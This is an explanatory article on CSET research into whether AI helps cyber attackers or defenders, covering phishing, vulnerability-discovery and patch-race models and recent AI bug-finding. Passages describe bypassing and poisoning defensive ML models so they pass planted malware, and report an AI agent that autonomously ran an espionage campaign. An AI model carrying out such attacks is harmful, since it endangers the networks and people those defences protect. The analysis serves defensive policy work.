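# CSET's analyses of whether AI favors cyber attackers or defenders

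## The question and CSET's first surveys of the techniques

The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) is a policy research organization at Georgetown University that studies how new technologies affect security. It opened in January 2019 and then started a project on cybersecurity and artificial intelligence, called CyberAI, with a grant from the William and Flora Hewlett Foundation. Ben Buchanan led the project, and CSET released his research agenda for it in May 2020. The agenda covered how machine learning (software that learns patterns from data instead of following rules a programmer wrote) might help attackers and defenders, and how people might attack the learning systems themselves. Much of the project's work since then bears on whether AI will help those who break into computer systems more than those who protect them.

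The project works from public material. Andrew Lohn, a senior fellow at CSET, told a US Senate subcommittee in 2022 that the center uses no classified sources and that he had no access to private corporate data. He added that there were "surely capabilities or incidents that I am not aware of." States keep their best hacking tools secret, so this limits all the analyses described below.

### The basic terms

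Suppose a dental practice uses a booking program with a flaw that lets anyone read the patient list by typing a certain string of characters into the web form. The flaw is a *vulnerability*, and the string, or a script that sends it, is an *exploit*. When the company behind the program learns of the flaw, it writes a fix (*patch development*). The practice then has to install the fix (*patch adoption*), which may happen that night or two years later. The practice's computer is an *exposed system* until the practice installs the fix.

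Instead of attacking the program, an attacker can email the receptionist a fake invoice containing malicious code, which is called *phishing*. It becomes *spear phishing* if the email greets the receptionist by name and mentions last Tuesday's delivery of gloves. A careful practice uses *defense in depth*, which means layering several safeguards rather than relying on any one. It runs a mail filter and antivirus software and puts patient records behind a second login, so that an attacker has to get past every layer.

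### A balance with several measures

The idea of an offense-defense balance comes from the study of war. The political scientist Robert Jervis set it out in his 1978 article "Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma" as a way to judge how likely rivals are to fight. Both sides have little reason to strike when the available weapons favor the defender, and much more when they favor the attacker. In land warfare, the usual rule of thumb is that an invader needs three times the defender's forces. But many writers on cyber conflict believe that offense has the advantage there, though Lohn (2025), in *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance*, found no consensus.

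The question is hard to answer partly because people measure the balance in different units. *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (2025), a study of organizations that lag behind in security, defines it by comparing what attackers and defenders invest. But Lohn points out that published estimates of the cost of an offensive operation differ by six orders of magnitude. Others measure damage, which has been large financially but mostly small and reversible in military terms. A third measure is coercion, because a small country that can threaten a large one's many digital targets gains influence even if it attacks less often. A fourth is inconvenience, such as a worker having to remember thirty passwords because the balance leans toward offense. Lohn concluded that a single definition is probably neither feasible nor desirable.

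One of his examples shows that whether AI favors defense can depend on whether one counts dollars saved or attacks attempted. In it, AI cuts everyone's costs by the same proportion. Defenders save more because they spend more in total, but attackers can now afford more attacks. For instance, using invented figures, if defenders spend $100 million, attackers spend $10 million, and AI halves all prices, defenders save $50 million and attackers save $5 million. But an attacker who keeps the old budget can launch twice as many attacks.

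People also conflate three separate questions: which side gains more from a given AI capability once both have it, which side uses it sooner, and which side is ahead overall, with or without AI. *Tipping the Scales* (2025), from the think tank Center for a New American Security (CNAS), argues that attackers have long had structural advantages, that AI has traditionally helped defenders, and that newer AI may end up helping attackers more. The answers can therefore differ, since AI can help defenders for years while attackers stay ahead. Lohn set aside the old dispute about who is ahead and considered only which side AI might favor. CSET's first reports were narrower still, examining the techniques one at a time to see what each could do.

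### What machine learning could do for an attacker

Buchanan, Bansemer and colleagues (2020), in *Automating Cyber Attacks*, divided an attack into six steps, a version of what the field calls the kill chain. The attacker studies a target (reconnaissance), joins malicious code to an exploit (weaponization) and gets it onto the target's machine (delivery). The attacker then sets up a channel for sending the code orders (command and control), spreads from the first machine to others (pivoting) and carries out the intended theft or sabotage (actions on objective). *Automating Cyber Attacks* first described how much scripted automation already did at each step, then examined where four families of machine learning would improve on the scripts.

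To CSET's researchers, writing phishing messages looked closest to practical use. They cited SNAP_R, an experimental program that wrote tweets aimed at particular accounts. In a small test published in 2016, 66 percent of recipients clicked its link; in a 2018 experiment, 20 percent did before Twitter suspended the account. The researchers judged that a text generator would be worth adopting even if it saved an attacker only 80 percent of the work of writing a spear-phishing email. They also expected machine learning to help attackers evade defenses and, less confidently, to help them find vulnerabilities. Attackers and defenders both look for vulnerabilities with fuzzers, programs that feed software thousands of unusual inputs and watch for crashes. Machine learning could help a fuzzer choose its inputs.

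They expected machine learning to help attackers little in other areas. NotPetya, a 2017 Russian attack that did billions of dollars of damage, spread through a known vulnerability and a common password-stealing tool, and machine learning would not have made it noticeably worse. Attackers also had trouble getting training data. Training a system to blend into a company's network traffic requires samples of that traffic, and an attacker who has broken in far enough to collect them may no longer need the system. Machine learning experts were scarcer than hackers, and people with both skills were scarcer still.

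Buchanan and colleagues called the question of whether machine learning will benefit attackers or defenders "almost certainly far too broad to be useful". A scoring system they described shows why, because it can help both sides. It predicts which vulnerabilities attackers are likely to exploit, and it let defenders reach the same level of security while fixing 76 percent fewer vulnerabilities than under an older scale. But attackers can use the same scores to target the flaws marked low-risk, which defenders will fix last. Buchanan and colleagues thought the advantage would go to whichever organizations had the people and money to use such tools well, probably states that were already powerful.

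These are judgments about the AI of 2020, when GPT-3 was new, writing an exploit for an unknown flaw was still "largely a human-directed endeavor", and a hacker who wanted machine learning usually had to gather data and build a model. Buchanan and colleagues acknowledged that easy-to-use tools might remove those barriers. In the longer term, they expected the most from reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error from a numerical reward. But a finished product that attackers could simply use arrived first. In November 2025 the AI company Anthropic reported that it had disrupted an espionage campaign in which an AI agent carried out operations on its own. *The Emergence of Autonomous Cyber Attacks*, a memo from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), describes it as apparently the first publicly known case of AI running multi-step attacks on well-defended targets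 by itself. Dotterrer, Hauptman and colleagues, in *Grand Challenges in Agentic AI for Cyber Operations*, date the first documented autonomous attack to September 2025 and see it as the point where a research capability became an operational threat.

### What it could do for a defender

The companion survey on defense, *Machine Learning and Cybersecurity*, came out in June 2021. Musser and Garriott (2021) reviewed the academic literature and sorted it by four stages of a defender's work: prevention, detection, response and recovery, and active defense, by which they meant deceiving or studying the attacker. They also separated two standards of success that enthusiasts and skeptics tend to mix up. The counterfactual standard compares how defenders fare today with how they would fare without machine learning, while the historical standard is whether the world has become safer.

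Machine learning easily passed the first test. Spam filters have relied on it since the early 2000s, and in some industries the number of daily events that might signal an attack had grown from several hundred to several million, far too many for people to read. The second test was whether the technology was transformative, which required either a lasting reduction in the number of threats that need a human response or a change in how defenders work. Machine learning did not meet that standard. In detection, where it had the longest record, Musser and Garriott found slow improvement that roughly kept pace with the attacks. A 2018 review of several dozen experiments had found that deep learning, the many-layered neural networks behind most recent progress, was not reliably better than decades-old methods at recognizing known kinds of intrusion.

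So they expected "incremental" gains, barring breakthroughs. They thought the largest change might come from making neglected defenses easier to deploy. Some surveys suggested that over 90 percent of organizations used antivirus software, while perhaps 25 percent used honeypots, fake machines that waste intruders' time and reveal their methods. Better malware detection would improve a defense most organizations already have, but a honeypot that sets itself up would give many of them a new one, which attackers would have to plan for.

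Musser and Garriott saw no clear overall advantage for either side, though some applications definitely favored one. Generated text favors attackers, because defensive chatbots that string scammers along only react to scams. Detection and honeypots favor defenders, since intruders have little use for them. Defenders can also collect far more data about their own networks than outsiders can, but an attack still has to work only once. Musser and Garriott deliberately set aside whether defenders would install these tools and what that would cost them.

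### Attacks on the defenders' own models

Attackers can target the machine learning systems that defend a network. The antivirus product Cylance became the standard example. Its main model blocked some legitimate games, so, as Musser and Garriott reconstruct it, the company added a second model that allowed files resembling approved games. Researchers at the firm Skylight Cyber then attached text from the game Rocket League to malicious files. *AI and the Future of Cyber Competition* (Hoffman, 2021) reports that the system passed 84 percent of 384 malicious files as benign. Cylance disputed the label "universal bypass" and said it had fixed the flaw.

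Hoffman argued that flaws of this kind differ from ordinary vulnerabilities because nobody can simply patch them. Developers have to retrain the model, and retraining against one trick can open the way to another. One research team had broken 13 published defenses in a row. Attackers could also plant a flaw during training. In one demonstration, tampering with one percent of the training data made a model pass specially marked malware 97 percent of the time. Persistence counts as well. Sven Krasser of the security company CrowdStrike observed that a detector which catches 99 percent of attempts will very probably fail against someone who makes 500 of them. The chance that at least one gets through is 1 − 0.99^500, or about 99.3 percent. (The sum treats the attempts as independent, which repeated tries at one product are not quite.)

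Hoffman used these findings to forecast how states would behave. A state that wants to fool a rival's machine learning defenses needs to know them in detail, so it has reason to break in early, perhaps while the rival is still training the model. A state that wants to harden its own defenses needs to know the rival's methods of attack, so it also has reason to break in early. The victim cannot tell whether an intrusion is spying or preparation for an attack, and in a crisis may assume the worst. This is Jervis's dilemma applied to computer networks, and it concerns the incentive to attack far more than the share of attacks that succeed.

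Hoffman acknowledged that this was a worst case. He assumed that machine learning would deliver sophisticated automated defenses at scale, at least for powers such as the United States and China, and that the weaknesses researchers had found in existing models would persist. He did not estimate how likely either was. His follow-up later that year, *Making AI Work for Cyber Defense*, examined whether learning-based defenses could in practice hold up against adaptive attackers without constant human supervision.

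### Training agents to defend a network

Lohn told the Senate in 2022 that cyber operations were "still human-intensive" for both attackers and defenders. Attackers had made little use of AI, probably because ordinary scripts already automated most of the work and a person only had to choose which one to run next. There had been hints that more automation was possible. In 2016 the US defense research agency DARPA held a contest in which fully automatic systems attacked one another and repaired themselves. The winner, which ran mostly on hand-written rules, faced top human teams the next day and finished last, though it outscored some of them for stretches.

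The last of these surveys, *Autonomous Cyber Defence* (Lohn, Knack and colleagues, 2023), examined how far learning could replace the rules on the defender's side. This joint study by CSET and the Alan Turing Institute in Britain took three months and included two literature reviews, 23 interviews with experts and experiments with published code. It concentrated on reinforcement learning. A defending agent trains in a simulated network, called a "gym". The agent picks an action, such as cleaning a computer that may be compromised. The simulation then works out the result and returns a reward and a new view of the network. A training program adjusts the agent to make well-rewarded choices more likely. After very many rounds, the agent may have learned a strategy that no one wrote down.

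The size of real networks makes this difficult. Ten computers, each running ten programs with ten security settings apiece, give a thousand possible actions, nearly three times the maximum of 361 moves available to a Go player. The gyms of the time were far smaller than any real network. In CAGE 2, a public competition, the agent guarded 13 computers and had 158 possible actions and 62 observations. The winning entry used only 36 of the actions, and its largest neural network had 6,372 parameters, compared with 8.2 million in the Go program AlphaGo.

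Size was one of several difficulties. An agent whose only goal is to keep malware off every machine can succeed by switching them all off, so designers also have to penalize lost service. Agents tended to perform worse when the network or the attacker's tactics changed slightly, and nobody yet knew how to give a trained agent an additional computer to defend. Lohn and colleagues found no autonomous defense system in operational use and called the technology a "long-term ambition". They could not say whether highly capable attacking agents would beat highly capable defending agents, or whether anyone could train good defenders without building dangerous attackers for them to practice against.

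They studied agents that learn to defend a network through reinforcement learning, mostly in very small simulations. The estimate of years to go was for that approach and is a poor guide to agents built on large general-purpose models.

### Why a list of uses does not settle the balance

The broad survey from 2020 lists better fuzzers as a gain for attackers, the one from 2021 lists them as a gain for defenders, and both are right. Suppose machine learning makes fuzzers three times as productive. That is roughly the gain that NeuFuzz, an experimental program, achieved over an adapted open-source fuzzer, measured by how many inputs each found that made software crash. If defenders run the improved fuzzer first on a program with few flaws, they may fix nearly all of them before anyone else looks. If the supply of flaws is practically endless, attackers will always find one that defenders missed.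 And if owners take months to install fixes, each discovery may help attackers before it protects anyone. A survey of techniques can establish that a better fuzzer is possible, but it doesn't measure how many flaws remain or how long a fix takes to reach the machines that need it, and these determine whether the fuzzer helps attackers or defenders more. In 2022 Lohn and Krystal Jackson, also at CSET, put such quantities into simple mathematical models.

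## The 2022 models of phishing and vulnerability discovery

Most mathematical models of cybersecurity describe the present. In *Will AI Make Cyber Swords or Shields?*, Lohn and Jackson (2022) used some of the simplest ones to look ahead. They fitted each model to past data, changed the inputs to imitate better AI, and calculated the results. Under this approach, someone who thinks AI will make phishing emails more convincing has to say by how much, and a critic can then dispute the number or the formula.

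Lohn and Jackson did not offer precise forecasts because they considered both the inputs and the structure of the models too uncertain. They expected the main benefit to come from stating assumptions openly enough for people to debate them. They wrote the brief for policymakers and put the equations in their companion paper of the same title (2022).

### The phishing model

The attacker in the model wants at least one person in an organization to fall for a message before anyone raises the alarm. A single alert ends the campaign, because defenders can use the links or headers in one reported message to find all the others. The model needs the click rate *p*, the chance *h* that a human reports a given message, and the chance *m* that software flags it. If the attacker sends *N* messages, the chance of an undetected success is

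P = [1 − (1 − p)^N] × [(1 − h)(1 − m)]^N

The first factor is the chance that at least one recipient clicks. The second is the chance that every message gets past both the people and the software.

For ordinary emails written without AI, Lohn and Jackson set *p* at 3 percent (roughly the median across organizations at the time), *h* at 1.5 percent and *m* at 1 percent. A single message then succeeds unnoticed 2.9 percent of the time. With 26 messages, there is a 55 percent chance of a click and a 52 percent chance of no alert, which multiply to a 28 percent chance of succeeding unnoticed. With 100 messages, a click is almost certain, but the chance of no alert drops to 8 percent, so the attacker's overall odds are lower. The odds peak at 26 messages and then fall because each extra message adds less to the chance of a click (someone has probably clicked already) but carries the same risk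 of an alert as the first.

| Case | Click rate | Human alert rate | Machine alert rate | Best number of messages | Chance of a click | Chance of no alert | Undetected success |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 3% | 1.5% | 1% | 26 | 55% | 52% | 28% |
| AI writes the emails | 30% | 0.5% | 1% | 9 | 96% | 87% | 84% |
| AI also improves detection | 30% | 0.5% | 25% | 2 | 51% | 56% | 28% |

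The second case assumes an AI that writes as well as a human spear phisher. In the third, detection software also improves and catches a quarter of the messages, which brings the attacker's chance of success back to 28 percent. Lohn and Jackson conceded that 25 percent might be too optimistic, since machines had struggled to recognize AI-written text. Under the formula, the same detector would hold the attacker's chance below 4 percent for ordinary emails with a 3 percent click rate, so better writing cancels a large defensive gain.

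The table in the brief misprints the human alert rate in the second case as 1.5 percent. The stated 84 percent success rate requires the 0.5 percent given in the companion paper. At 1.5 percent, the attacker would do best by sending eight messages and would succeed about 77 percent of the time.

Lohn and Jackson concluded that organizations which attackers already target might see little change despite the rise from 28 to 84 percent, because attackers who cared enough about a particular ministry or bank could already write nine good emails by hand. They expected a larger change at organizations that had been too obscure to attract tailored phishing, because AI makes it cheap to target them too. GPT-3 wrote a sample email for the brief for less than half a cent. At that price, sending nine tailored emails to each of 1,000 small firms would cost under $45, and at the modeled rate of 84 percent,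 about 840 of the firms would end up with an intruder they had not noticed. This excludes the cost of researching the recipients, which Lohn and Jackson thought computers could do easily from public, leaked or stolen data. They advised obscure organizations to share what they learn, since a malicious address that one firm reports can be used to protect the others.

### How much the phishing result depends on its assumptions

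The model treats each message as a separate chance of detection because an AI would write each one afresh. Lohn and Jackson noted that detectors might instead look at technical data the messages have in common, in which case additional messages would add little risk. They did not work this case out. If the improved detector has a 25 percent chance of recognizing the whole campaign and otherwise misses all of it, the attacker's best choice is 12 messages, and the chance of undetected success is about 70 percent, compared with 28 percent in the original model. The finding that better detection can offset better writing therefore depends heavily on the assumption that each email is a separate chance of detection.

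The assumption that one report exposes the whole campaign also overstates the defender's chances. If nobody reads the report until the intruder has moved to another machine, only the first factor in the formula matters. The attacker's chance of success then rises with every email, from 55 percent at 26 ordinary emails to 95 percent at 100, so the attacker has no reason to limit the number sent.

Field evidence is consistent with Lohn and Jackson's assumption that AI raises the click rate. *Beyond Autonomous Attacks*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS) in Washington, cites a Microsoft finding that people are 4.5 times more likely to click on AI-generated phishing emails than on traditional ones, which is less than the tenfold rise in the model. Applying the Microsoft ratio to the 3 percent baseline gives a click rate of 13.5 percent and an undetected success rate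 of 61 to 71 percent, depending on whether recipients report AI-generated emails as often as ordinary ones. The ratio covers only clicks, so it cannot be used to test the model's claim about alerts or to determine whether the extra victims work at organizations that attackers used to ignore.

CSIS supports the broader view that AI has made familiar attacks easier without changing their nature. Leaked chats from the ransomware group Black Basta show members discussing ChatGPT as a way to draft phishing messages. CrowdStrike expects moderately resourced groups to gain the most, because they know enough to check an AI's output but used to lack the staff to work at scale. This concerns which attackers benefit, but an increase in the number of groups that can run many campaigns at once would fit the 2022 expectation that phishing would spread to more victims.

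### How a search for vulnerabilities runs dry

The second model describes how many vulnerabilities a search finds over time. Its simplest automated searcher is a black-box mutational fuzzer, which creates inputs by randomly changing parts of a valid one, such as a video file, without analyzing the program's code. It finds shallow flaws within days and then mostly finds the same ones again, because random changes almost never produce the exact combination needed to trigger a deeper flaw.

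People searching for flaws also slow down, but much less. Companies run bug bounty programs, which pay outsiders for reporting vulnerabilities, and the reports keep coming for years. Earlier research had found that both kinds of search follow a power law:

R = C × t^(−α)

Here *R* is the number of new vulnerabilities found per week and *t* is the time in weeks. *C* is the rate at week 1, which is high if the software has many flaws or the searcher is good at finding them. The discovery exponent α determines how quickly the rate falls. Each time *t* doubles, the rate is multiplied by 2^(−α). It falls to an eighth with the fuzzer's α of 3 (measurements ranged from 2 to 4), but only to about three quarters with the α of 0.4 for a crowd of bug bounty hunters.

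Lohn and Jackson estimated *C* from published experiments. One team had run a fuzzer on FFmpeg, a widely used library for handling video, for 18 days and recorded 400 distinct crashes. Across all the software that team tested, 363 separate bugs caused 4,000 crashes, so the FFmpeg crashes probably came from about 36 bugs. That gives the fuzzer a *C* of 85.5, which is probably too high because many bugs are not vulnerabilities. For the human crowd, they estimated a *C* of 6, based on about ten finds in a typical first week.

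Adding up the weekly rates from week 1 to week *T* gives the total number of finds:

S = C / (1 − α) × [T^(1−α) − 1]

The sum starts at week 1 because the formula gives an infinite rate at time zero. Real bounty programs also get an initial rush of reports that does not fit the curve. Lohn and Jackson compared the fuzzer and the human crowd with two hypothetical AI systems. One has the human exponent and works ten times as fast. The other has the human *C* and an exponent of 0.04, which makes it much better at finding flaws after the easy ones are gone.

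| Searcher | C | α | Finds after one year | Finds after ten years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fuzzer | 85.5 | 3 | 43 | 43 |
| Human crowd | 6 | 0.4 | 97 | 416 |
| Ten times faster | 6 | 0.4 | 416 | about 1,690 |
| More creative | 6 | 0.04 | 271 | about 2,520 |

In the row for the faster system, one year of its work equals ten years of the human crowd's. It leads at first, but the creative system overtakes it after a little more than three years. The fuzzer makes 99 percent of its finds by week 10. After ten years, the human crowd still finds a new vulnerability about every two weeks, and the creative system finds between four and five a week.

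The total grows without limit if the exponent α is below 1, but if α is above 1 the total can never exceed C / (α − 1), which is about 43 for the fuzzer.

### Speed, creativity and a finite supply of flaws

Lohn and Jackson therefore advised developers of discovery tools to aim for speed and be wary of creativity. Before software is released, a faster fuzzer can find every flaw it will ever find, so the vendor can fix those flaws before customers are exposed. A creative tool keeps finding flaws long after release. Each one gives defenders more work and may give attackers a way in, and large numbers of them would strain understaffed security teams. In 2025, Lohn similarly advised rewarding reliability over originality.

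The advice has a weakness even within the model. When a fuzzer stops finding flaws, the program still contains every flaw that fuzzers cannot find, and a patient human attacker has an exponent of about 0.4. A vendor who avoids creative tools leaves those flaws for others to find. The model does not distinguish between discoveries by attackers and defenders, so it cannot show how many of the creative searcher's discoveries an attacker would have made anyway. The advice is also hard to follow because a government that declines to fund creative tools cannot stop rivals from building them.

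A more basic objection is that software contains a finite number of flaws. If so, a creative search before release could remove nearly all of them, and creativity would help the defender most. Lohn and Jackson accepted that the number of flaws must be finite and that real discovery rates must eventually fall below the curve, but replied that this could take many years and that human bug hunters were "not showing signs of those limits yet".

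Whether the reply holds depends on how many flaws the program has and how quickly they are found. In an invented program with 500 flaws, the human crowd would still have flaws left to find after ten years. The creative system, if it followed its curve to the end, would find the last one in a little under two years, which is too late for most release dates. A system that was equally creative and ten times faster would need about ten weeks. Lohn and Jackson treated speed and creativity only as alternatives, not as traits of the same system.

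### Discovery since Claude Mythos Preview

AI systems with both qualities arrived within four years. IAPS's *Mythos and the Evolving Cyber Landscape* dates the first previously unknown vulnerability found by an AI model to 2024, and reported finds stayed in single or double digits through most of 2025. On April 7, 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a general-purpose language model that had found thousands of serious flaws in about a month. The company also started Project Glasswing, which gave selected companies and open-source developers early access so they could search important software for flaws before models of similar ability became widely available.

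In *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities*, Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026) put a program and its source code on an isolated machine and asked Mythos Preview to find a vulnerability. The model read the code, guessed where a flaw might be, and ran the program to check. They assigned different files to different copies of the model, which kept the copies from finding the same bug hundreds of times, and had a final copy discard trivial reports. A thousand runs on the operating system OpenBSD cost under $20,000 and produced several dozen findings, including a 27-year-old flaw.

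One of the flaws Mythos Preview found was in FFmpeg, the library that had supplied the fuzzer's figures for the 2022 model. FFmpeg's video decoder numbers the sections of a frame, but it also uses one of those numbers to mean "no section". In a frame with 65,536 sections, a real section gets that number, and the decoder then writes outside its memory. Ordinary videos have only a handful of sections per frame, and a fuzzer that changes them at random is very unlikely to produce so many. Fuzzers and human reviewers had missed the flaw for 16 years. Carlini and colleagues did not consider it critical and thought it would be hard to exploit, but it illustrates how software can still contain flaws after a search has stopped finding them. In the terms of the model, Mythos Preview has a much smaller exponent than a fuzzer. How much smaller is unknown, because measuring it would require a record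 of how the number of flaws found grows with search effort on one unchanged program.

Carlini and colleagues drew a different lesson from the history of fuzzing than Lohn and Jackson did. When fuzzers first came into wide use, people worried that they would help attackers. They did, but they later became a standard defensive tool. Carlini and colleagues expect language models to follow the same path and favor defenders in the long run, after a transition that "may be tumultuous". But in Lohn and Jackson's 2022 account, fuzzers were good for defenders because they ran out of new vulnerabilities to find, which weakens the analogy.

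Mozilla's *The zero-days are numbered* addresses the objection about finite flaws. In April 2026, Mozilla fixed 271 vulnerabilities in its Firefox browser that Mythos Preview had found. An earlier Anthropic model had led to 22 fixes. Mozilla concludes that "the defects are finite" and that defenders could soon find them all. Its main evidence is that an elite human researcher could have found every flaw that Mythos Preview did. Firefox consists of modules that people can reason about, so Mozilla does not expect future models to uncover entirely new kinds of flaw. In a footnote, it acknowledges that AI-written code might become too complex for people to follow, and that flaws might then multiply faster than anyone could find them.

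The Firefox figures since then do not settle the matter. 何 (2026), in *AI抓漏量暴增 Firefox團隊近三成精力疲於修補漏洞*, a news report from Taiwan, says that OpenAI's GPT-6 Cyber has found 81 more flaws in Firefox since April. That is fewer than the earlier 271, as would be expected if the supply of flaws were shrinking. But a different model searched, with an unknown amount of effort, and the browser's developers had kept adding code. The same report puts security fixes at 27 percent of the Firefox team's engineering effort, up from about 10 percent a year earlier. Counts of published advisories are an even poorer guide. Braun and Kerschbaumer (2026), in *Firefox Security & Privacy Newsletter 2026 Q3*, explain that Firefox now publishes a separate advisory for each memory flaw its own staff find, instead of grouping them as it used to.

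The records of curl, a small and heavily reviewed program for transferring data that runs on billions of devices, are easier to interpret because its lead developer, Daniel Stenberg, publishes so much about them. In *curl up 2026 summary*, Stenberg (2026) recalled that Mythos had found only one flaw in curl. This was not evidence that few flaws remained, since by November the project had confirmed 81 vulnerabilities in 2026. Stenberg (2026) reported in *Twenty-two pending curl vulnerabilities* that the October release fixed 22, including one of high severity, a grade curl had given only twice since 2021. Before that release, the project had counted 215 security fixes in its history.

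There are also signs that serious finds are becoming rarer. In November, an Anthropic scanning service reported 45 vulnerabilities to curl. According to Stenberg's *curl on OSS-Scanner*, the maintainers confirmed five, all of low severity, and classed 36 as ordinary bugs. They had recently raised their threshold for classing a bug as a vulnerability, which partly explains the low share. Finds elsewhere look more serious. A Google analysis, reported by Kovacs (2026) in the trade publication SecurityWeek, found that AI-discovered vulnerabilities are more likely than others to let an attacker run code remotely.

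Vulnerability discovery has sped up across open-source software as a whole. *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026), by the security company VulnCheck, tracked Anthropic's count of possible vulnerabilities from 23,019 in May to 26,153 in early September and 37,966 in early November. Discovery would have slowed if Anthropic had kept searching the same software in the same way. Because both the search and the software changed, the rise shows that plenty of flaws remain overall, but not that any one program has an endless supply. Over the same autumn, the number of findings marked as duplicates jumped from 2 to more than 1,600. Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) attributes the jump to a review of the company's own records, which found many copies of the same bugs, so it may not be a sign that the supply of undiscovered flaws is running low.

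So far, little of this has visibly helped attackers. VulnCheck linked 442 publicly cataloged vulnerabilities to Anthropic and found that attackers had exploited two of them. Public records understate the benefit to defenders too, because outsiders cannot see the flaws that Glasswing partners such as Microsoft find and quietly fix in their own products (Cornelißen, *Glasswing*, 2026).

The 2022 warning has held up best on workload. The curl maintainers accepted no vulnerability reports in July 2026 so that they could rest and work on other things. By November 2, Anthropic (2026) had reported 5,087 vulnerabilities to open-source projects, and to its knowledge the projects had patched 629. *Dynamic Attack Surfaces* (Cosandal, 2026) uses a mathematical model to connect discovery to this limit on defenders' capacity. In the model, when AI speeds up attackers and defenders by the same proportion,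 the defenders' bottleneck can shift until the expected number of attacks per flaw has no upper bound. Even after a patch is finished, machines remain vulnerable until their owners install it.

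## The 2022 model of the race between patches and exploits

The third model in the 2022 study starts when a vulnerability becomes public. Defenders then have to write a patch and get it installed, while attackers have to write an exploit and spread it. Lohn and Jackson calculated how the share of machines at risk would change if AI sped up one of these steps.

The paper's example was Log4Shell, a flaw in an Apache logging tool that many Java programs include. A researcher told Apache about the flaw on November 24, 2021, and Apache had a patch ready when it announced the flaw on December 9. That head start and round-the-clock work by security teams kept the worst fears from coming true. Four months later, systems all over the internet were still vulnerable because their owners had not installed the patch.

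### The stages and the data behind them

A 2017 study by Frank Li and Vern Paxson found that 78 percent of vulnerabilities already have a patch when they become public. The model covers the other 22 percent. Lohn and Jackson fitted the delays in that study to a Weibull curve, a standard formula for waiting times:

Share of flaws with a patch by day t = 1 − e^(−(t/18.2)^0.57)

The 18.2 is the number of days it takes for 63 percent of these flaws to get a patch. Because the exponent is below 1, the longer a flaw has waited, the less likely it is to get a patch on any given day. By this formula, half of the flaws have a patch within ten days and 93 percent have one by day 100.

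Patch adoption follows a simpler curve:

Share of machines patched t days after the patch appears = 1 − e^(−t/144)

Each day, about 0.7 percent (1 in 144) of the machines that still lack the patch receive it. Lohn and Jackson chose this rate to match a 2015 study in which, for about half of the vulnerabilities, half of the affected machines were patched within about 100 days.

For exploit development, they used a study of ExploitDB, a public archive of exploits:

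Chance that an exploit exists by day t = 0.135 × t^0.349 × e^(−0.00079t)

The chance is 13.5 percent after one day, passes 50 percent at about day 50 and reaches 62 percent by day 100. The formula's last factor keeps the chance below 100 percent to account for flaws that never get an exploit. The formula peaks at 80 percent around day 440 and then falls. A cumulative probability cannot fall, so the formula is usable only for a little over a year.

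Lohn and Jackson compared this curve with the records of a private exploit developer who had written exploits for 160 vulnerabilities. They got a close match by assuming that the developer had passed over about 80 others. But they picked that number to make the curves fit, so the comparison supports the model's timing of exploits but not its figure for the share of vulnerabilities that get one.

The 2022 model leaves out the time an exploit takes to spread. Attackers can already spread a working exploit very quickly with ordinary tools, so AI can save them little time.

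### From the curves to exposed machines

A machine is exposed if it lacks the patch and an exploit exists, so

Exposed share = share unpatched × chance that an exploit exists

The unpatched share depends on how long a patch takes to appear and how long owners then take to install it. A machine patched on day 100 may have waited 10 days for the patch and 90 for installation, or 60 and 40, and the model adds up all such combinations. Exposure starts low because few exploits exist, peaks at 41 percent on day 55 and falls to 8.5 percent after a year.

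Lohn and Jackson gave their policy results for day 100 only as percentage changes. The table recalculates the underlying shares from their formulas.

| Case on day 100 | Unpatched | Exploit exists | Exposed | Change in exposure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 0.60 | 0.62 | 0.37 | |
| Instant patch writing | 0.50 | 0.62 | 0.31 | down by a sixth |
| Adoption five times faster | 0.15 | 0.62 | 0.10 | down by three quarters |
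| Instant exploits | 0.60 | 1 | 0.60 | up by 60 percent |
| Instant exploits and instant patches | 0.50 | 1 | 0.50 | up by a third |

The last row shows why equal progress in writing code helps attackers. An attacker can use an exploit as soon as it is finished, but a patch protects nobody until owners install it, and many wait because a faulty update can break their systems. An AI that wrote both instantly would remove the attackers' main delay, but defenders would still have to wait for owners to install the patch, which takes longer than writing it.

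Writing patches instantly would reduce exposure even less across all vulnerabilities, because 78 percent already have a patch at disclosure. If those follow the same adoption and exploit curves, average exposure on day 100 is 0.32, and writing patches instantly would lower it only to 0.31.

Lohn and Jackson write in the brief that fivefold faster patch adoption would reduce the number of exposed machines on day 100 by 400 percent, and CSET's one-page summary, *Cyber Swords or Shields?*, repeats the figure. But the number can't fall by more than 100 percent. The error probably arose because baseline exposure (0.37) is about four times the exposure with faster adoption (0.10), which is a reduction of about three quarters. The brief also describes the gain from instant patch writing as "twenty times less" than the gain from faster adoption, but the correct ratio is between four and five. Neither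 error changes the ranking of the two technologies.

### How far the assumptions hold

The model treats the stages as independent, though Lohn and Jackson acknowledged that flaws which are quick to exploit may also be quick to patch. The stages also affect each other directly. Attackers can compare the old and new versions of a program to find the flaw, so releasing a patch can speed up exploits while few machines are patched, which raises exposure. News of an exploit prompts owners to patch sooner, which lowers it. A formula that multiplies two separate averages leaves out both effects.

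The single adoption curve causes a larger problem, because organizations differ so much in how quickly they patch. Suppose a patch is available from the first day, 40 percent of machines belong to organizations that take 40 days on average to install it, and the other 60 percent belong to organizations that take 400. Half of the machines are then unpatched on day 100, as under CSET's curve. After a year, 24 percent are still unpatched, compared with 8 percent under that curve. A single curve can therefore fit the first months well but badly understate how many machines stay unpatched for years.

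The exploit curve looks too high for vulnerabilities in general. Flashpoint's *Global Threat Intelligence Report* counted 21,667 vulnerabilities disclosed in the first half of 2026 and found public or working exploit code for 19 percent. If disclosures were spread evenly over those six months, CSET's curve would predict about 57 percent. Public counts miss exploits that attackers keep private, but they also include exploits that don't work. VulnCheck (2026) tracked more than 14,400 exploits for vulnerabilities cataloged in 2025 and linked much of that year's growth in exploits to AI-generated code, some of which did not work.

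A lower exploit rate would strengthen one of CSET's warnings. If only 20 percent of flaws had an exploit by day 100, baseline exposure would be 0.12. Faster patch adoption would still cut exposure by three quarters, but instant exploits would multiply it by 5, compared with 1.6 under the original figures.

### Patching in 2025 and 2026

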